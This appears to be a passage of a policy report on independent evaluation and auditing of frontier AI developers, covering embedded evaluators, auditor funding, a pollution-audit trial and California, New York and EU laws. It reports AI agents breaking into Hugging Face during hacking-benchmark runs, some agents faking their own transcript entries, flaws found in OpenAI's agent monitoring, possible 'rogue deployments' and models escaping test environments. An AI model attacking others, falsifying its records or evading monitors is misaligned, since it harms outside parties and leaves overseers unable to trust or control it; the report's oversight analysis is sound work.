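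Customers use Astra with the filters on, so these rates don't apply to them. The rates are more relevant inside OpenAI, because the company had also turned off its cybersecurity filters for the ExploitGym runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. The institute published its report on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have learned of the results earlier, but the public learned of them too late to have any say in the release.

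### Effects on safeguards and releases

Outside checks have changed safeguards. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to try to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI says it has since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them. A METR employee had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new vulnerabilities.

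No public evidence shows that any of these outside checks delayed a release. A committee of OpenAI's board has delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's nonprofit oversight. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up models on other occasions. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why these delays happened. The committee has authority over releases, whereas METR and the UK institute can only report what they find.

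Fixing every known flaw might not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls to be enough as agents become more capable. If that is right, checkers will need to follow how models behave during training and internal use, which they can't do in a short visit after an incident.

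### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in a September 2026 essay and pledged to adopt it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on September 12. A month later, CNBC (2026) noted that neither pledge specified who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards. The signers want developers to admit several groups of evaluators, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they write.

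Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies were already business partners.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what the letter asked for. On October 15, the company announced that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In the spring, Anthropic still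 had the power to block METR's review completely.

METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

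OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.
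- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it learns.

Publication rights vary a great deal between these arrangements and the earlier ones:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may publish |
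|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | The full review, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | A full report; OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether it mattered |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report; the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |
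| METR inside Anthropic | Its own assessments without approval; Anthropic may request redactions in a few categories |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Under one of Apollo's terms, it may not publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers still could not tell whether OpenAI was protecting a secret or hiding a failure.

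Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and welcomes the agreements as a first step, but argues that the agreements don't fulfill Altman's pledge. The assessments are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro quotes the company as linking the agreements to a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, because a six-week look at selected tests may be very useful but isn't continuous or much like the access an employee has.

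### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked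 company secrets, which he denies. All three warned that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. OpenAI denies that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organizations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

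The two accounts conflict about OpenAI's motive but may describe some of the same conversations. An employee whose job was to explain internal data to METR could easily have told it something that OpenAI considered off-limits. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. The November agreement shows that OpenAI did not end the relationship, although Balesni had complained that evaluators had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. CNBC reports that former colleagues have told Balesni they are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with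 METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI could reassure its staff by publishing a rule on what they may tell an evaluator, and outsiders could then check future dismissals against that rule.

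## Who does the checking and who pays for it

METR took no money from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but it still needed OpenAI's transcripts, computing credits and staff. An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for access. Both kinds of dependence matter when choosing who should check whether a developer meets a safety duty, and the six main candidates differ in which kinds they have.

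| Checker | Can check well | Lacks | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Dangerous capabilities, misaligned behavior, a developer's argument that its model is safe | Staff, and any power to demand access | Donors and developers' goodwill |
| Commercial testing firms | Well-defined tests, run for many clients | Freedom to disappoint a client | Developers' fees |
| Accounting firms | Records, and whether a company followed its own procedures | Expertise in testing models | Fees from the companies they audit |
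| Government institutes | Threats that involve secret or dangerous information | Flexible budgets and hiring | Politicians, and developers' consent where access is voluntary |
| Internal audit teams | Unreleased models and internal decisions | Independence | The developer's management |
| Whistleblowers | Facts that a company hides or misstates | A view of the whole company | Legal protection, and someone willing to act |

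### Nonprofit evaluators

METR's funding has grown quickly. Its tax filing for 2024, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, almost all from contributions, and expenses of $8.2 million. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024.

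Most of this money comes from foundations and individual donors. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a funder and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they came from people below senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). It does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates.

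Barnes told Business Insider that staff was now a tighter limit than money. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, while nobody listed in its 2024 tax filing had earned more than about $275,000 in total. In November 2026 METR's website named about two dozen technical staff. If the six employees it sent to Anthropic are all technical, roughly a quarter of them are working with one developer. The list also includes Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry for Redwood Research, so two separate evaluators may draw on the same few people.

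Many evaluators used to work for the developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that critics question its independence. Few people outside the developers have learned how to train a frontier model, so an evaluation organization that refused to hire former employees would know much less. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees may still own shares in their old company. Evaluators may also hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

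Donors can introduce a different bias. Several of METR's funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. These funders might be more interested in findings of danger than of safety. Some organizations also rely heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists on its *Support us* page a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

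A nonprofit that several developers trust can make comparisons that no single developer could. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

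The four companies gave METR this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Others share a single connection and reach its usage cap before they can run a thorough evaluation.

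### Firms, internal auditors and whistleblowers

Commercial firms can grow faster than nonprofits if developers pay them enough. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments.

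Good tests are expensive. The commercial evaluator EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least as much as the lowest estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit.

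Accounting firms have not needed such tests, because they mostly examine records and procedures. They could probably establish whether a developer's managers saw a test result before a release, but not whether the test was any good. Miles Brundage, whose nonprofit AVERI promotes AI auditing but doesn't conduct any, thinks accounting and testing firms could enter the field. He suggests "dream teams" that combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and a university (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). That would fill the gap in expertise, although developers could still outbid the team for its best members.

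Internal audit teams have the access that outsiders must negotiate for. They can follow an unreleased model from training to use and compare what managers promised with what they did, so they are good at finding mistakes that the company wants to fix. They are much less useful when managers caused the problem, unless the audit teams can report to the board or an outside auditor.

A whistleblower can reveal what even a fairly thorough audit misses. Auditors who receive a list of a developer's models may be unable to tell that one is missing, but an engineer who works on that model knows it exists. However, an employee usually sees only one part of the company, and nobody can schedule a disclosure. Whatever OpenAI's reason for dismissing three safety researchers, the case also shows that employees may fear losing their jobs if they speak out. A regulator that relies on whistleblowers will learn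 of some breaches without knowing how many it missed.

### How payment changes a finding

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that gives it a bad report. The company doesn't have to threaten the auditor, who knows which reports are likely to win more work. The auditor may not intend to mislead. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

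Credit rating agencies are one example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate how safe the packages were. According to Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. The problem was not simply a lack of expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

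Arthur Andersen had another conflict of interest at the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that it earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and that it ignored signs of fraud. Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed, but by then Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of American public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, but companies still paid their own auditors.

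Both examples are famous because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often payment biases an audit. They also can't show whether a different payment system would have helped. The best evidence on that question comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports.

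Plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost them, so they were presumably inventing some of the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on a trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

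1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, at the same place and usually within a couple of weeks, without warning the plant or the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate according to these repeat checks.

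The researchers also had some of the other plants' readings repeated to measure false reporting under the old system. Auditors at those plants falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors getting the work.

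About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues infer that the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports.

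The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A comparison from the second year suggests that pay for accuracy improved reporting, but it was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy, because a fund can pay an AI evaluator just as it can pay a pollution auditor. But payment was a larger part of the problem in Gujarat than it is for an evaluator like METR. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, so it had reason to let auditors in. AI developers in the United States can refuse to let an evaluator test an unreleased model. If access stays voluntary, an evaluator paid from a central fund still has a reason to avoid displeasing developers.

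Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do roughly the same job, but AI evaluators are few and specialized. SecureBio works on biological risks and Apollo on covert misbehavior by models, so a lottery might assign a question about viruses to a team that specializes in deception. With three or four competent teams in each field, a developer would soon know all of them. A public body could still choose the team for each job, which would at least stop developers from picking the one they expected to be most lenient.

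Repeat checks are easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let another evaluator run the same test on it, whereas smoke from a chimney changes by the hour. If the second evaluator uses the same software and scoring rules and gets a very different result, someone has probably made a mistake or cheated.

The harder problem is agreeing on what counts as a correct result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, and a second evaluator could in good faith choose another rule. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more for systems of several agents than for single models. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore be risky. If "accurate" meant agreeing with a second evaluator, both would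 have a reason to use the most conventional test, even if an unusual one was more likely to reveal a danger.

So the Gujarat system could work now for narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran a specified test on a specified version and reported the score correctly. It would work less well for broad questions, such as whether an internal monitoring system is good enough. The effect on plants' behavior also depended on a regulator that could punish them, so a more truthful AI audit may change little if nobody can act on it.

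### A market in private regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic want private regulators to compete. In the regulatory market they proposed in 2023, the government would set required safety outcomes and license private organizations to make sure developers achieved them. Developers would choose among the licensed regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of measuring safety. A private regulator could penalize a developer without dropping it as a client, and the government could withdraw the license of a regulator that failed to ensure those outcomes.

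This would spare lawmakers from specifying each test. They could set a limit on a certain harm and leave the method to organizations that can hire specialists and change their tests quickly. But someone would still have to measure the outcome. If the outcome is a rare catastrophe, it might take years for the government to tell whether a regulator was effective or just lucky.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends a related scheme. Under it, independent verification organizations would check developers against standards set by the government, and developers that joined would get partial protection from liability. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and technical experts would determine whether a model met the standard. Freedman argues that this division would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. California has since passed its own law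 on such organizations.

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, objects that facts can still be politicized, as vaccines have come under political attack despite the evidence that they are safe. His main objection is that a developer will choose the verifier that approves its models fastest and at the lowest price, so verifiers will provide only the minimum the government requires. Scholl also says Freedman's scheme lacks the penalties that Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators, so a verifier could punish a developer only by giving up its own revenue.

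Customers might not correct this. A company that buys an AI model may prefer one with fewer restrictions if other people would bear most of the harm. People who buy a building, by contrast, want it to meet the fire code because they could be inside during a fire.

The audit market in Gujarat supports Scholl's prediction, since competition there drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Verifiers of frontier AI would probably not charge so little, because they would have only a few famous clients and journalists would be watching. They might still compete for clients by asking fewer questions.

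### Remedies

Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for inaccurate reports, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting. Few people were comparing the reports with actual pollution. The threat to withdraw a license is therefore weak unless someone repeats a sample of the verifier's work. It is also weak when there are very few verifiers. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because the market has so few, and a government with only three competent AI verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient.

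Fines and lawsuits could make the verifier bear more of the cost of a bad report. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000. An invented example shows how little this might deter. Suppose a verifier earns $600,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, but would lose it by writing a damaging report. Honesty would cost it $3 million. If a softened report had a 5 percent chance of coming to light and leading to the same fine, the expected penalty would be

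0.05 × $745,000 = $37,250

The fine would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the lost contract. If repeat checks raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, that threshold would fall to $15 million. The calculation assumes a verifier that cares only about money. Most people who do this work care about more than that, but a rule also has to work for the least scrupulous license-holder.

Liability on this scale would be hard to impose on a nonprofit. METR had $5.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024, so a claim for $60 million would have bankrupted it without compensating many victims. Verifiers could buy insurance if insurers were willing to price the risk. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible assessments, but concede that this is difficult because AI could harm many customers at once. They also want liability laws to make clear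 who is responsible for harm, so that developers have a reason to want rigorous assessments.

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. It would rotate assessors after a set period with one developer and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. No developer could dismiss an assessor by ending a contract. But if membership were voluntary, a developer could still leave, and the nonprofit might hesitate to upset a company that supplied much of its money. A legal duty to contribute would solve most of these problems.

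Having the state assign verifiers would go further, because developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but a public body could give more assignments to verifiers whose results held up when others repeated them, much as Gujarat's new system paid auditors for accuracy. Verifiers would then compete on reliability instead of price. This would require repeatable tests, and it would favor familiar methods unless some of the money went to developing new ones.

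Requiring audits by law also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

### When the state should do the auditing

Governments can also do the work themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems to see when they do. The cases were mostly American:

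- aircraft safety, radio devices and medical software;
- company accounts and financial securities;
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, government contractors and electricity networks;
- large online platforms, for which they used the European Union's rules.

Public bodies were more involved where a few companies dominated the market or where an audit was "critical", meaning that outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, the checks were costly or the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help collect the evidence and judge it themselves. For radio devices, private auditors do both, and the government checks the auditors. There are far too many kinds of radio device for a public body to examine each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

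Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power on most of these measures. A few developers dominate the market, the risks are uncertain, and tests of whether a model can help with weapons produce information that nobody should publish. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors could examine company governance, most security practices and performance on standard benchmarks, under public oversight. This division is sensible because it gives private firms the work that resembles existing audits and leaves secret information to the state.

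Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would need hundreds of full-time staff in a country with an AI industry the size of America's. They based this estimate on a comparison of staff numbers in the other industries, scaled to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Testing for one threat might take up to a dozen auditors. Many of the staff would have to be specialists, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, where they make up more than 70 percent of the auditing teams.

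Stein and colleagues call the estimate a rough first approximation and warn that an industry's size may not determine how many audits it needs. They also did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked. They assumed that a system works when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, so the study is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

Funding such a body is feasible. AVERI's plan to spend $13 million on 14 staff over two years comes to about $460,000 per person a year. At that rate, 300 government auditors would cost about $140 million a year. Five developers paying $10 million to $50 million each would raise $50 million to $250 million, and Stein and colleagues recommend combining industry fees with public money. But 300 auditors is more than eight times METR's workforce, and METR already struggles to hire even with salaries that few governments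 could match. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms whom the public body could call on quickly, but many of them would come from the small group that developers and nonprofits are trying to hire.

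## Disclosure duties and inspection by governments

A government that can't hire hundreds of auditors can still make developers write down their precautions and hold them to what they wrote. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a novice trial on every new model before release. If it releases a model in March and runs the trial in May, anyone who knows the two dates can see that it broke its promise, which is a breach under a law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", the dates would be weak evidence of a breach.

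California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to document their precautions. The European Union's AI Act does the same and lets a regulator demand evidence and test the model. American and British government institutes also test models, but only with the developers' agreement.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its identity checks on cloud customers. SB 53 has lighter requirements, and companies can fill in the details as they work out best practices. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

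A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that it sets no particular standard for any of these disclosures. The framework is one of four kinds of document that the act requires:

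| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
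| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The transparency report is the most useful of these to outsiders because they can compare it with the developer's framework. A large developer must summarize the results of its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. A court could therefore check later whether the redacted material showed that the developer had broken a commitment.

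The California act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for a large developer's failure to follow its framework. A company that forgot a promised test would therefore still be in breach.

### What counts as an incident

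The incident reports cover less than one might expect. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

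The attack on Hugging Face would probably not meet any of the first three definitions, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion. The fourth might apply, because some agents faked entries in their own transcripts and the benchmark tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would first have had to decide that this behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that decided otherwise would have no duty to report that hundreds of its agents had broken into another company.

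Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments made in response to the bill's opponents limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. That reduces paperwork but leaves out most near misses, which could warn a regulator before anyone is hurt.

The public learns even less, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year, starting January 1, 2027. During the reporting law's first year, the public had no official count of the incidents developers had reported.

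### Employees and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

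Contractors lost SB 53's whistleblower protection during the bill's passage, and engineers who don't work on risk have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people an employee may safely tell also omits outside evaluators, so speaking to METR would not by itself bring someone under SB 53's protection. This matters because OpenAI has dismissed researchers in a dispute over such contacts. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a small change to the law and would make embedded evaluation more useful.

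Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the act. An earlier version of the bill set penalties of up to $10 million, but the final act caps them at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the act counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The act does not explain how to count violations, so if a developer skipped a promised test for six models, a court might find one violation or six.

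The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand test records. Newsom acknowledged that the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in February that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

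### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compares it with the laws in California and Illinois. All three states use the same compute threshold and require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Each law applies to any developer whose models are available to people in that state, wherever the company is based. Illinois also requires annual independent audits.

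New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register with the state from November. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. Hochul's office also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office may matter more than the larger penalty because its staff would be responsible for reading the documents.

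The state laws may not last in their present form. A federal law could preempt SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to tell states not to act while taking no action itself.

### Whether disclosure rewards vague promises

A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company's framework promises to test every model on 100 novices and to withhold any model that doubles their success rate, while another's promises only to "consider relevant evidence before release". If the first company tests only 90 novices, it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second company could skip the trial without breaking its framework. The first company's more specific promise exposes it to more legal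 risk, so its lawyers will probably advise it to be less specific.

SB 53 limits this problem slightly. A framework has to cover all ten subjects, and publishing a document that doesn't comply is a violation. But the act does not specify how much detail is enough. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, which appeared just over a year after Newsom signed SB 53, lists this among the questions California still has to settle, along with which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports. California could require each commitment to state which test the developer will run, on which version of a model and by when. Developers could still choose their own tests, but they could not satisfy the law with a statement that no evidence could contradict.

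The defense of disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write better rules. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It also binds companies that had disclosed little. Lawfare points out that the law turns the voluntary practice of a few developers, such as Anthropic, into a duty for the rest. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed, so the realistic alternative to a weak disclosure law may have been no law.

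California has begun to consider stronger rules. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts on November 18, 2026. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

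Defenders of disclosure had hoped for this sequence, but SB 53 was only partly responsible for it. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Much of what the public knows about the worst incidents comes from OpenAI's announcements and from METR's investigation, which OpenAI agreed to voluntarily. The evidence that SB 53 generates on incidents and internal use goes mainly to the state in confidence. That evidence may have informed the recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell.

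### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

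The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or unless they search early and find none. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few evaluators are qualified. If every qualified biosecurity team were busy when a developer searched, the developer could release its model based only on its own tests, although the Code requires it to take the extra uncertainty into account.

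The Commission has much stronger powers than any California office under SB 53. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could in principle compel developers to provide the evidence that METR had to negotiate for.

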